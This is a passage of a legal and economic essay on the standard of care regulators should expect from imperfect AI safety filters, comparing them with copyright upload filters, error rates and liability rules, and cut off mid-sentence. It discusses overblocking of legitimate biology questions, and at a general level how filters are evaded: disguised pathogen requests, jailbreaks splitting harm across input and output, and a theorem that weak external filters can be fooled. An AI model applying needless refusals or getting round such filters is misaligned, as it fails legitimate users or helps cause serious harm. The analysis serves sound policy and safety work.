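# What standard of care regulators should expect from imperfect AI safety filters

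## Filters, their errors and the idea of a standard of care

An AI safety filter is a classifier or a trained refusal that blocks harmful requests to an AI model or harmful outputs from it. A classifier is a program that sorts text or images into categories such as "harmful" and "harmless". Developers rely on safety filters mostly to prevent grave misuse, such as getting help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Upload filters do a related job in copyright. They compare the files people upload to a platform with a database of protected works and block, monetise or track the matches. Legislators and courts had to decide what to expect of upload filters years before the same problem arose for AI models. Both kinds of filter err by letting some harmful or infringing material through and by blocking some material that is lawful and harmless.

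Suppose a biology teacher asks Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, to explain the structure of an antibody for a lesson, and the filter blocks her question. The example is invented but realistic. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson et al., 2026) reports the model's responses to medical exam questions soon after its release. On two of the test sets, refusals clustered in basic science, including antibody structure. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched the model with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but preferred that to delaying the whole model for weeks or months.

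Suppose a man wants to grow a dangerous pathogen and describes the work as vaccine research. His request reads like many honest ones, because makers of live vaccines also have to grow the pathogen they are vaccinating against. The filter passes the request, and the model gives him a useful answer.

In deciding which of these two errors to hold against the developer, the law needs to consider both how serious the error is and how much the developer is at fault. Most people will say the second error is the one to penalize, since a pathogen is worse than a spoiled lesson. But the developer chose the first error knowingly and imposed it on a great many people, whereas the second may have come from a disguised request that no one could have recognized.

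### How an upload filter works

The best-known upload filter is Content ID, which YouTube runs for large copyright owners. A rightsholder supplies a reference, which is a private copy of the song or film. YouTube's *What is a reference?* explains that the platform uses this file to make a digital fingerprint, a compact description of the sound or picture that a computer can compare quickly with others. The system then checks each new upload against the database of references and places a claim on any video that matches.

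The rightsholder's settings determine what happens after a match. YouTube's *How Content ID works* lists three possible actions: blocking the video, running advertisements against it (sometimes with a share of the revenue for the uploader), or only collecting its viewing statistics. The action can differ by country, so the same video may earn money for a record label in one country and be blocked in another.

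The rightsholder also decides how much similarity triggers an automatic claim. YouTube lets rightsholders set conditions based on the length or percentage of the upload or the reference that matches, and on whether the match is in the audio, the video or both. They can send doubtful matches to manual review instead. A low threshold catches short clips from pirated films, but it also catches home videos in which a song was playing on the radio.

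This arrangement lets the party that gains from strictness choose how strict to be, while the uploader is the one harmed by mistakes. YouTube limits this somewhat by restricting the system to owners of exclusive rights in a substantial body of frequently uploaded material, who can lose access if they repeatedly make erroneous claims.

Upload filters can also block lawful uses of a work they have identified correctly, and better fingerprints would not fix this. A match shows that two recordings are alike but not whether the use is lawful. If a critic shows thirty seconds of a film in order to discuss it and a pirate posts the same thirty seconds, the software finds the same match.

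### How AI safety filters work

Nobody can give a filter a copy of every dangerous question, because the same request can be worded in endless ways. AI developers instead train their filters on examples and hope the filters will also work on wordings that were not in those examples. They also layer several filters.

The innermost layer is trained refusal, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes refusal training for biological, chemical and cybersecurity content, including training against jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards). OpenAI trains the biological refusals separately from its classifiers, so that a jailbreak that defeats one layer is less likely to defeat the next. It also trained the model to apply a stricter boundary, which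 it can switch on for accounts it assesses as higher risk.

Two kinds of classifier operate outside the model. An input classifier examines the request before the model answers. An output classifier examines the answer, often while the model is still producing it, and can cut it off. OpenAI does both checks for its image generator, screening the request before it reaches the image model and checking the finished picture before the user sees it.

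To build such classifiers, Anthropic writes what it calls a constitution, a set of rules that defines harmful and harmless categories. It uses the rules to generate many artificial prompts and answers, varies their style and language, and trains the classifiers on the result. It also adds a fixed set of benign queries from a contractor so that the classifiers block fewer harmless requests.

An input classifier and an output classifier each check only half of a conversation, and attackers have exploited this. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report attacks in which neither half looked harmful without the other. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the question. It withstood attacks better but used about 50% more compute. To reduce this, they added a smaller classifier in front, which screens all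 traffic and passes roughly a tenth of it to a more accurate classifier that needs more compute. A false alarm at the first stage does the user no harm, because it triggers a second check rather than a refusal. Anthropic compares this to escalating a request to a manager. In the latest version, the first stage is a "probe", a very simple classifier that reuses numbers the model has already computed while answering.

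Account-level monitoring looks beyond single conversations to what a person does over time, since a message that seems harmless alone may look different as the tenth in a series. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated tools that flag accounts or conversations for trained staff to read in context. The staff may dismiss the flag, refer the case for closer investigation or close the account, and the company notifies the police where it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal. Anthropic keeps all traffic for its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests and partly to find requests it blocked by mistake.

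A wrongly blocked user may get a slightly poorer answer, lose some time, or get no answer at all. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer the requests its classifiers caught, and that users would be told. Okonkwo and colleagues did not find this when they tested the model through its programming interface. In all 1,945 refusals they logged, the interface listed Fable 5 as the responding model, and many of the replies were empty. Anthropic advised blocked users of an earlier Claude model to rephrase the question, switch to another model or send feedback.

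### Counting the errors

Every decision of a filter falls into one of four cells. The figures here are invented, for a filter that handles 1,000 requests.

| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 80 (correct block) | 20 (miss) |
| Harmless request | 45 (wrong block) | 855 (correct pass) |

A miss, or false negative, is harmful or infringing material that the filter lets through. A wrong block, or false positive, is lawful or harmless material that the filter stops. Wrong blocks are called overblocking when they become so common that they restrict lawful use.

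The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful or infringing (here 100 of 1,000 items, or 10%). Recall is the share of harmful or infringing items that the filter blocks (80 of 100, or 80%). Precision is the share of blocked items that are harmful or infringing (80 of 125, or 64%). The wrong-block rate is the share of harmless items that the filter blocks (45 of 900, or 5%).

Precision and the wrong-block rate are easy to confuse, and people can cite whichever suits their case. A developer can truthfully say that this filter blocks only 5% of harmless requests, while a critic can truthfully say that 36% of its blocks are mistakes. Both figures are based on the same 45 wrongly blocked requests, but the first is a share of all harmless requests and the second is a share of all blocked requests. Real traffic to an AI model contains far less than 10% harmful requests, which lowers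 precision further. Developers often publish yet another figure, the share of all traffic that the filter blocks. In the table that is 12.5%, which includes both correct and wrong blocks.

Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which the filter blocks. Suppose the developer in the example raises the threshold so that the filter now blocks 60 harmful requests and 9 harmless ones. The wrong-block rate drops from 5% to 1% and precision rises to 87%, but misses double from 20 to 40. The classifier is no better or worse than before; the developer has accepted more misses in exchange for fewer wrong blocks. Cunningham and colleagues made this kind of decision openly. For their first comparison, they set the thresholds so that each system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with chatbots, and then measured how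 well each resisted people paid to break it.

A better classifier can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. Anthropic describes its August 2026 update to Fable 5 as an improvement of this kind. At launch, the filter had a wide safety margin, which meant it blocked many requests that were very probably benign. The company then rewrote the rules, retrained the classifier and narrowed the margin, and it says the new classifier separates benign from risky queries more finely. Outsiders who see many wrong blocks can't easily tell whether a cautious threshold or a crude classifier is causing them.

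The table is also hard to apply to much of biology, because nobody knows which row a request belongs in. Anthropic counts a false positive when the classifier flags content outside the scope of its rules, and those rules cover "dual-use" work, such as virology and toxicology, that can serve good or bad ends. A filter that stops an honest virologist has therefore worked as intended by Anthropic's count, but has made a wrong block by the definition used above. The same problem arises with misses. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that the company cut off several users in 2026 without knowing whether they were trying to develop a pathogen. If they were, any help they got before the ban was a miss, and if they were not, the ban was an error.

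### What the law means by care

A standard of care is the level of precaution the law expects, and falling below it is a breach. The idea belongs to negligence, the branch of American and English law that makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that a claimant must prove the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused an injury.

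Courts today define the duty as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. But ordinarily nobody has a duty to stop a third person from doing harm, unless there is some special relationship or the defendant actively increased the danger. A claimant injured by the man with the pathogen would have to argue that a model which helped him increased the danger.

The usual measure of breach is reasonable care, meaning the precautions a prudent person would take in the circumstances. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), the main considerations are how foreseeable the risk was, how grave the possible harm was, and how burdensome the safeguards needed to prevent it would have been. The measure is objective. As Choi explains, a developer cannot plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, and following industry practice is no defence if the whole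 industry lags behind. But reasonable care does not require techniques from cutting-edge research that are not yet established in practice. A developer who never tested a filter against well-known jailbreaks would struggle to show reasonable care, while one who had not yet adopted a method published last month probably would not.

The test for causation is whether the injury would have happened anyway. A developer may argue that no additional safeguard would have stopped the particular request, or that the malicious user was the real cause. The second argument is weakened by the fact that courts have sometimes treated such misuse as foreseeable.

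The two opening cases differ on the requirement of an injury. The typical injury in negligence is bodily harm or damage to property, and courts often dismiss claims for purely economic loss, so the biology teacher has almost nothing to sue for. It is far easier to bring a negligence suit over a miss that ends in someone's death than over a million wrong blocks. Anyone who wants the law to discourage wrong blocks will mostly have to look to contracts and statutes.

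Under strict liability, defendants pay for certain harms however careful they were, as with someone who uses dynamite. A Rhode Island bill that AI Frontiers discusses came close to this for AI. It would have made developers liable for some injuries to non-users even if they had taken considerable care. A safe harbour, by contrast, shields a firm from liability if it meets listed conditions. California's SB 813 proposed one for AI developers who comply with standards set by third parties.

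Lawyers in continental Europe also distinguish a duty of result from a duty of effort. A carrier who agrees to deliver a parcel owes a result and, with narrow exceptions, is in breach if the parcel does not arrive. A doctor owes an effort and is in breach if the treatment was poor, but not simply because the patient died. The "best efforts" that Article 17 of the EU Copyright Directive demands of platforms sound like a duty of effort. If developers had a duty to let no harmful request through, each of the 20 misses in the table would be a breach. Under a duty of effort, a miss would not be a breach in itself, and a court would have to ask how the developer built the filter, tested it, set its threshold and responded when it failed.

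Developers already say that their filters will sometimes fail. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic said it was likely impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, a technique that works on most questions in a given field, and in August it wrote that false positives would inevitably remain. A standard of care therefore has to identify which errors show a lack of care, and an error alone is little evidence of that. The man with the pathogen may have used a trick that no tester had ever seen, or one that had circulated for months. The teacher may have run into a safety margin that the developer chose deliberately, or a classifier that nobody had tested on school biology.

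## Why errors cannot be removed, and what theory says about the duty

Knowing why a filter made an error helps in judging whether the developer is to blame. Some errors come from a crude classifier, and the developer can reduce them by building a better one. A better classifier does much less to reduce errors that come from missing information, disagreement about what counts as harmful, or people who study the filter to beat it.

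### Four sources of error

The scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap. A student who asks how a nerve toxin works may get a score of 0.6, while a would-be poisoner who phrases his question blandly gets 0.5. Any threshold low enough to block the poisoner also blocks the student. Better training data and a larger classifier can reduce the overlap, so money and skill have more effect on this kind of error than on any other.

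Sometimes the text doesn't contain the information needed to classify it correctly. Suppose 1,000 people send a model the same sentence about growing a virus, and one of them wants to hurt someone. A classifier that reads only the sentence has to give all 1,000 requests the same score, so it either misses the harmful one or wrongly blocks the other 999. The developer would need other information, such as who the user is or what else they have asked, and collecting it costs money and reduces privacy. Upload filters have the same problem with parodies and the critic's film clip. Infojustice, a website on intellectual property, discusses political speech that was blocked because songs by 2Pac and Marvin Gaye were playing in the background.

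People who have all the context may still disagree about the rule. *Efficient copyright filters for online hosting platforms* (De Chiara, Manna and colleagues, 2024) points out that legal exceptions for parody, caricature or criticism are ambiguous and need interpretation. The rules for AI are even less settled. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser told Quanta Magazine, in *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), that human values "seem to be a moving target". If two qualified reviewers disagree about 4 requests in every 100, one of them will count an error on each of those four whatever the filter does, so the filter's error rate averaged over both reviewers cannot fall below 2%. Clearer rules would help the reviewers agree, but the rules themselves might be bad.

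Even a good measurement of a filter goes out of date as opponents adapt. A filter with 95% recall on a test set stops 95% of the harmful requests in that set, but a determined person can rephrase and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 92% chance of getting through. At 99% recall, the chance would still be about 39%. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer who monitors accounts may ban the person long before the fiftieth try. Still, recall per request is a poor guide to how well a filter stops one persistent person. Against such people, care consists largely of noticing and fixing the filter's weaknesses quickly.

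### The impossibility result

Developers who want to show that misses are unavoidable can now cite a mathematical proof in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025).

Their main theorem concerns filters that read a request before the model does. They represent honest users as a source of innocent requests and require the filter to let nearly all of these through, since a filter that blocked everything would never miss a harmful request. They then prove that, for any such source, there exist a model and a second source whose requests lead the model to produce harmful output, such that no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell these requests from the innocent ones.

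The proof assumes that innocent requests are varied enough, which they surely are. It also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals while in use, although its builders may query the model as often as they like when training it. Finally, it assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic problems that take a long chain of calculations to solve, and adding processors doesn't shorten the chain. Cryptographers have good candidates but haven't proved that any of them has this property.

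The theorem also requires the filter to be far weaker than the model. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture that Gluch gave at MIT, states how much weaker. If the model runs for time t, the filter's running time must grow more slowly than t to the power ε, where ε is some constant between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and the model took a million steps, the filter would be limited to fewer than about a thousand. A filter with a tenth of the model's computing power may therefore not be weak enough for the proof to apply.

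*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), the version that appeared at a machine learning conference, concludes that resources for safety "must match or exceed" those for capability. It supports this by noting that commercial filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect. That is true, and it is a fair warning against under-resourced filters. But the theorem does not show that a moderately smaller filter must fail, or that an equally large one would succeed. Marinov and Fitzgerald remark that an equally powerful filter might also be open to attack.

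Ball and colleagues prove that a model that misbehaves in the required way can exist by constructing one. They do not show that any particular model on the market misbehaves like that, and Marinov and Fitzgerald state outright that the theorem does not imply that a given, honestly trained model is open to jailbreaks. The 2025 version concedes that the constructed model's behavior may be contrived, but argues that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. It cites the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that experts had regarded as a theoretical edge case. Quanta Magazine reports that a related group, led by Jaiden Fairoze, later used an attack inspired by the theory to get forbidden answers from several commercial chatbots. The gap between filter and model is therefore a real weakness in some products, but how many misses it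 causes in ordinary traffic remains an open question because the theorem contains no rates.

The theorem does not cover the probe in Anthropic's latest filter or trained refusal, because the probe reads the model's internals and trained refusal is part of the model. Being outside the theorem does not make either one safe, so both need to be judged by tests.

Ball and colleagues also prove that a filter that checks the model's answers may be unable to tell harmful answers from safe ones, even if it runs longer than the model. This result sounds stronger, but its weak point is the meaning of "harmful". According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which re-examines the proof, the construction changes the measure of harm along with the model, so that answers the filter has passed count as harmful even where the prompts were innocent. Ball and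 colleagues themselves say that output filtering is easy whenever harmful answers are easy to recognize. Their example of a hard case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. By contrast, a competent virologist can usually recognize a working protocol for a pathogen. The result therefore applies most strongly to harms that become apparent only after someone has acted on the answer.

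Quanta Magazine's headline, that AI protections "will always have holes", is a reasonable summary for the public but a poor one for a court. If time-lock puzzles exist, the theorem implies that no developer could comply with a law requiring an external filter that uses little compute to stop every harmful request to any possible model while letting honest users through. But the theorem is no defense for a developer whose filter missed a jailbreak that had circulated for months, because the developer could have stopped it.

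### Rare harm and the arithmetic of blocking

Even without clever attackers, the rarity of harmful requests makes it difficult to filter a popular model. Suppose a model receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. These figures are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the true ones. The filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones, and both rates sound excellent.

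The filter catches 950 harmful requests a day and misses 50. It also blocks 0.1% of nearly 100 million harmless requests, which is about 100,000. Only 950 of the roughly 101,000 blocked requests are harmful, so the filter's precision is about 0.9%, meaning that more than 99 of every 100 requests it blocks are harmless.

At the current threshold, a developer who banned every blocked user would be punishing innocent people almost every time. Staff could not easily read all the blocked requests first, because at two minutes each that would take about 420 people working eight-hour days.

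Now suppose that the developer, worried about the 50 misses, makes the filter stricter.

| Per day | Original threshold | Stricter threshold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 99% | |
| Wrong-block rate | 0.1% | 0.5% | |
| Harmful requests blocked | 950 | 990 | +40 |
| Misses | 50 | 10 | −40 |
| Wrong blocks | about 100,000 | about 500,000 | about +400,000 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 0.2% | |

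The developer stops 40 more harmful requests and blocks about 400,000 more harmless ones, or 10,000 for each extra harmful request stopped. The change reduces total harm to everyone only if missing a harmful request does more than 10,000 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. That may well be true for requests about a dangerous pathogen, but it is plainly not true for requests to reproduce a song lyric.

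The answer depends heavily on the share of requests that are harmful. If 10,000 of the daily requests were harmful, the same tightening would catch 400 more of them while wrongly blocking nearly the same number of harmless ones. It would then be worthwhile if a miss were at least about 1,000 times as bad as a wrong block. With 100 harmful requests a day, the ratio would be about 100,000. The same filter with the same settings could therefore be too lax for one service and too strict for another. Judging the threshold requires an estimate of how much harmful traffic the service receives, and usually only the developer can make one.

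### The Hand formula

American lawyers have a standard formula for this sort of comparison, which Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose from its moorings. He wrote that liability depends on whether B is less than P times L, where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P is the probability of an injury and L is the size of the loss. A reasonable person takes a precaution if it would cost less than the loss it can be expected to prevent. *Restraining ChatGPT* (Sarel, 2023), an economic analysis of liability for AI, explains that the comparison is marginal, meaning that the cost of an additional precaution is compared with the harm that this addition prevents.

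Hand had reasoned similarly in a 1932 case about tugboats that missed a storm warning and lost their cargo because they had no working radio receivers. Most tugs had no such radios, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites the case in discussing developers of advanced AI.

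The burden of the stricter threshold, B, is 400,000 additional wrong blocks a day, plus whatever the change costs the developer. Suppose a wrong block costs one dollar on average, since most people rephrase the question or look elsewhere. Leaving aside the developer's costs, B is then $400,000 a day. The stricter threshold yields 40 additional catches a day, so the law should require it if the average miss does more than $10,000 of damage.

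Most misses do no damage, because the user was only curious, could have found the answer in a library, or tried something and failed. But if one miss in a million led to a disaster that cost $10 billion, the average miss would cost $10,000, and the two settings would be equally good.

The relevant comparison is between the stricter filter and the original one. The original makes 950 catches, with about 105 wrong blocks per catch. The stricter filter makes 40 more catches, but each adds 10,000 wrong blocks. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong block, the developer should therefore keep the original threshold. Comparing the stricter filter with no filter at all can easily suggest the opposite, because its 990 catches come with about 500,000 wrong blocks, an average of roughly 505 per catch.

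The same logic applies to single requests. *An Economic Model of Intermediary Liability* (Grimmelmann and Zhang, 2023) treats a platform as a firm that cannot be sure whether an item is harmful but can estimate the probability. In the example above, about one in 10,000 of the requests that only the stricter filter blocks is harmful. Blocking them means treating a 1-in-10,000 chance of harm as enough reason to refuse someone an answer.

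Moving the threshold is rarely the only precaution available, though. Suppose a second classifier, which rechecks doubtful requests, would catch the same 40 requests with no additional wrong blocks and would cost $20,000 a day to run. It is worth buying if a miss costs more than $500. A developer could have a good reason not to tighten the threshold but no good reason to go without the second classifier. A claimant should therefore have to name the precaution that the developer failed to take, and the court should consider the wrong blocks it would have caused. Otherwise the court will see one injured person and one miss, and will find it hard to keep in mind the 400,000 people whom a tighter threshold would have wrongly blocked.

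### Why firms block too much or too little

The Hand formula works well when the firm that chooses a precaution also bears its burden. A tug owner who installs a radio pays for it, but an AI developer who tightens a filter passes most of the burden to users.

Suppose a wrong block costs one dollar, of which the developer bears five cents in lost business and the user bears the rest. The developer must also pay for all the damage that misses cause. Tightening the filter then costs the developer only $20,000 a day, so it will tighten whenever a miss costs more than $500. For society as a whole, tightening is worthwhile only when a miss costs more than $10,000. If a miss costs between $500 and $10,000, the developer will choose the stricter setting to save money, even though that setting does more harm than good.

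If the rule were reversed, so that the developer paid the full dollar for each wrong block but little for misses, it would make the filter too loose. If the average miss did $50,000 of damage and the developer expected to pay $100 of that, it would refuse to tighten the filter. It would even save money by switching the filter off, because the original setting makes about 105 wrong blocks for each catch, so the developer would pay about $105 to avoid an expected $100.

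De Chiara and colleagues model this formally for copyright. In their model, a platform earns advertising revenue from what people upload and chooses how strict its filter should be. Without liability, the platform installs no filter, because blocking uploads only reduces its revenue. If the law protects it from liability as long as it removes infringing material after a complaint, it filters a little to receive fewer complaints. But it ignores infringements that nobody detects and the losses to uploaders and viewers when the filter blocks lawful work.

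They then derive the penalty, d, for each detected infringement that would lead the platform to choose the filter that is best overall:

d = (1 − η)H / η − (V + B)[γβ + (1 − β)(1 − η)] / [(1 − β)η]

H is the harm to the copyright owner from an infringing upload that stays online, and η is the chance that the owner detects it. V is the benefit to viewers, and B is the benefit to the uploader. β is the share of uploads that are lawful, and γ measures how many lawful uploads the filter blocks as it becomes stricter. The part before the minus sign makes up for undetected harm, and the part after it reduces the penalty to allow for what users lose.

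The best penalty depends heavily on the share of uploads that are lawful, as an example with invented numbers shows. If H is 100, V and B together are 10, η is one half and γ is 0.2, the best penalty is 86 when half of all uploads are lawful. It falls to 54 when 90% are lawful and to 14 when 95% are, although each infringement does as much harm as before. A legislator who considered only the platform and the copyright owner would set the penalty at 100 in all three cases. The economic explanation of overblocking is that the law penalizes platforms for missing infringements but not for blocking lawful uploads, and the penalty becomes more excessive as infringement gets rarer.

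This may not fully apply to AI. Harmful requests are far rarer than infringing uploads, which is a reason for lower penalties, but a single one can do vastly more harm, which is a reason for higher ones. The prediction that a firm without liability will not filter also fits AI developers badly. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries, without waiting for a court to hold it liable for misses. Reputation, fear of future regulation and worries about catastrophe evidently also motivate developers to filter. I expect these motives to be weaker where the harm is small, scattered and unlikely to be reported in the press.

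Spier and Van Loo (2025) dispute the view that liability makes platforms overcautious. In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, they argue that American courts and legislatures gave platforms immunity because of two shallow economic ideas, both of which they reject: that market pressure would make platforms police bad actors anyway, and that liability would inevitably chill innovation and access. The arithmetic above is compatible with their view. Liability for misses leads to overblocking when users bear the harm from wrong blocks, and a legislature can change who bears it. De Chiara and colleagues propose a similar change for copyright, with penalties for copyright owners who send inaccurate complaints as well as for platforms that filter badly.

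### Negligence, strict liability and safe harbours

In the simplest textbook case, negligence and strict liability lead to the same precautions. Sarel imagines a developer who can spend an extra hour reviewing code, at a cost of $100, to reduce the chance of a $20,000 loss from 10% to 9%. Without the review, the developer's expected cost is $2,000 under either rule. With it, the expected cost is $1,900 under strict liability ($1,800 in damages plus $100 for the review) and $100 under negligence, since a careful developer owes no damages. The developer therefore does the review under both rules. Hua and Spier (2023), in *Platform Liability Rules*, likewise find that both rules can lead platforms to take efficient precautions.

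This symmetry doesn't hold for filters, because the developer doesn't bear the whole cost of the precaution. Strict liability for misses leaves the user's 95 cents out of the developer's calculation. Under negligence, a court can include them by counting wrong blocks as part of the burden B and refusing to call a developer careless for keeping a threshold that was right overall. This advantage is considerable, but it depends on the court having good information. Strict liability requires less information because the court never has to decide which threshold was right. It leaves that decision to developers, who know much more than judges about what their filters can do.

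Courts also make mistakes, and under a negligence rule a developer faces heavy liability for falling just short of the standard of care. In Sarel's example, failing to spend $100 exposes the developer to $2,000 in expected damages. A firm that is unsure what standard a court will apply has reason to aim well above the one it expects, and Sarel notes that this can lead to excessive precautions. With a filter, extra caution means more wrong blocks, most of which burden someone other than the developer.

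Strict liability is better than negligence at controlling how much of a risky activity a firm undertakes. Suppose a product would earn its developer $1,500 but cause $2,000 of expected harm even with every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, a developer that takes those precautions doesn't have to pay for the harm, so it launches the product and keeps the $1,500. Under strict liability it would expect to lose $500, so it doesn't launch. In an AI case, a court applying negligence would ask whether the model had a decent filter, while strict liability would also make the developer consider whether it should release the model to everyone.

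A safe harbour gives firms more certainty, but its effect depends on its conditions. Sarel warns that if compliance removes all liability, even firms that could cheaply do more will do only enough to comply. A safe harbour that required 99% recall and set no limit on wrong blocks would reward the stricter threshold in the table whether or not it was worth adopting. One that required only prompt repairs after a complaint, as in the copyright model, would do nothing about undetected harm.

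None of these rules works properly when the firm cannot pay. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, observe that damages give a company no financial reason to prevent losses beyond the value of everything it owns. Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion, and each miss carries a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from a miss is $1 million, but the developer's own expected loss is only $50,000, so it has one-twentieth of the incentive it should have.

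This could offset the tendency to overblock. In the earlier example, the developer also bore only one-twentieth of the loss from a wrong block, so the two distortions would happen to cancel exactly. But with a smaller firm or a larger disaster, the filter would be too lax.

Compulsory insurance and liability caps don't solve the problem either. Kierans and colleagues describe the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps liability for nuclear accidents at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Victims get paid quickly up to the cap, but the cap doesn't limit the damage an accident can do.

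The economist Steven Shavell identified four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and rules set in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. Sarel applies them to ChatGPT and finds that developers' superior knowledge and the cost of regulation favour lawsuits. That seems right for everyday errors in a chatbot's answers. But both kinds of filter error give reasons for rules set in advance. Missed catastrophic misuse gives a strong reason, because the developer may be unable to pay for the harm. Wrong blocks give another, because victims will hardly ever sue over losses too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

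### When the loss is extreme and its probability unknown

One objection is that this arithmetic doesn't help with the most serious harms, because nobody knows how likely it is that a missed request will lead to an engineered pandemic. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that the likelihood of AI catastrophes can seem unclear. In the example of a $10 billion disaster, the break-even probability was one in a million. If the true figure is one in 10 million, the average miss costs $1,000 and the stricter filter costs more than it saves. If it is one in 100,000, the average miss costs $100,000 and the stricter filter saves far more than it costs. An honest expert might be unable to choose between those figures, so when the possible loss is large enough, the result depends almost entirely on a guess at the probability.

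The sceptic is right that a court can't find the best threshold for pathogen requests by multiplying probabilities by harms, but it isn't obvious what should replace the arithmetic. If any chance of catastrophe, however small, justified blocking a request, a developer would have to block nearly all of biology and much of chemistry and computing. Wrong blocks can also have extreme consequences. The 400,000 people whom the stricter filter stops each day may include someone working on a vaccine, and the probability that a block delays her work enough to matter is also tiny and unknown.

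Some duties don't depend on the disputed chance of disaster. If one classifier catches more harmful requests than another with no more wrong blocks and at trivial cost, a developer should use it whether that chance is one in 100,000 or one in 10 million. The same goes for testing against jailbreaks that are already public. The formula can also be used to work out what a developer's choice of threshold assumes. A developer who picks the original threshold can calculate that this makes sense only if fewer than one miss in a million ends in a $10 billion disaster. Biosecurity experts can then judge whether that rate is believable, and although they may disagree, they will be debating the question that determines whether the threshold is justified.

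The remaining choice is how much risk to accept, and there is little reason to leave it to a jury after a disaster, when the developer may be bankrupt. Van der Merwe and colleagues recommend setting rules in advance for losses too large for damages to deter. A legislature writing such a rule would still face the trade-off in the table, and would have to decide how many harmless requests filters may block for each harmful one they stop.

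## What copyright law asked of upload filters

The US Congress in 1998 and the European Union in 2019 both had to decide how much lawful material platforms may remove to stop copyright infringement, and both expected mistakes. The American statute shields platforms that remove too much and leaves users to complain afterwards, while the European one forbids platforms to block lawful uploads. Neither sets a permitted error rate. Germany came closest to setting one by specifying in its own law how many seconds of a film an automatic filter must let through.

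### Notice and takedown in the United States

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) created Section 512 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*. Internet companies faced a real possibility of liability for their users' infringements and persuaded Congress to create four safe harbours, according to the law professor Tyler Ochoa in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026). The safe harbour for hosting is the one that matters for upload platforms.

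A host pays no damages for an infringing file that a user uploads, as long as it does not know of the infringement or of facts that make it apparent. Once it learns of the infringement or receives a proper notice from the copyright owner, it must remove the file quickly. It must also earn nothing directly from infringing activity that it can control, and have a reasonable policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts.

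A host can meet these conditions without a filter, because Congress expressly provided that protection does not depend on monitoring the service or looking for infringement. Ochoa reports that appeals courts have for the same reason read the knowledge condition to require knowledge of specific infringing material, since a duty to act on general awareness would force a host to go looking. A host can therefore miss a million infringing uploads and stay protected if it never learns of them. YouTube's Content ID goes beyond what the statute requires.

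Congress also wrote a procedure for correcting wrong notices. To avoid liability to the user, the host must promptly tell her that it removed her material. She may reply with a counter-notice stating that the removal was a mistake. The host then forwards the counter-notice to the complainant and restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant goes to court first.

Section 512 encourages hosts to remove videos. A host that ignores a valid notice loses the safe harbour, but one that follows the procedure and removes a video in good faith isn't liable to the uploader, even if a court later finds the video lawful. The duty to restore covers only removals that follow a formal notice, so section 512 doesn't require a host to restore an upload that its own filter blocked.

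The two sides also take different risks when they sign their forms. The complainant must state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, but only his statement that he is authorised to act for the owner is made under penalty of perjury. The user must declare under penalty of perjury that she believes the removal was a mistake. She must also provide her name, address and telephone number and consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*. A person who posted an anonymous video attacking a company would have to give that company her home address to get the video back.

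### The weak remedy for false notices

Under section 512(f), anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing must pay the resulting damages, including legal fees. The leading case concerned a 29-second video of Stephanie Lenz's young son dancing to a Prince song. Universal had YouTube remove it in 2007, and Lenz sued.

In *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp* (2015), the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a takedown notice. Fair use is the American exception that permits some unlicensed copying, for instance in criticism. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Dancing Baby Grooves to Mixed Victory* (2015) points out that the ruling requires little care toward uploaders. The owner only has to believe sincerely that the use infringes, and is not liable for thinking about fair use carelessly and reaching a foolish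 conclusion.

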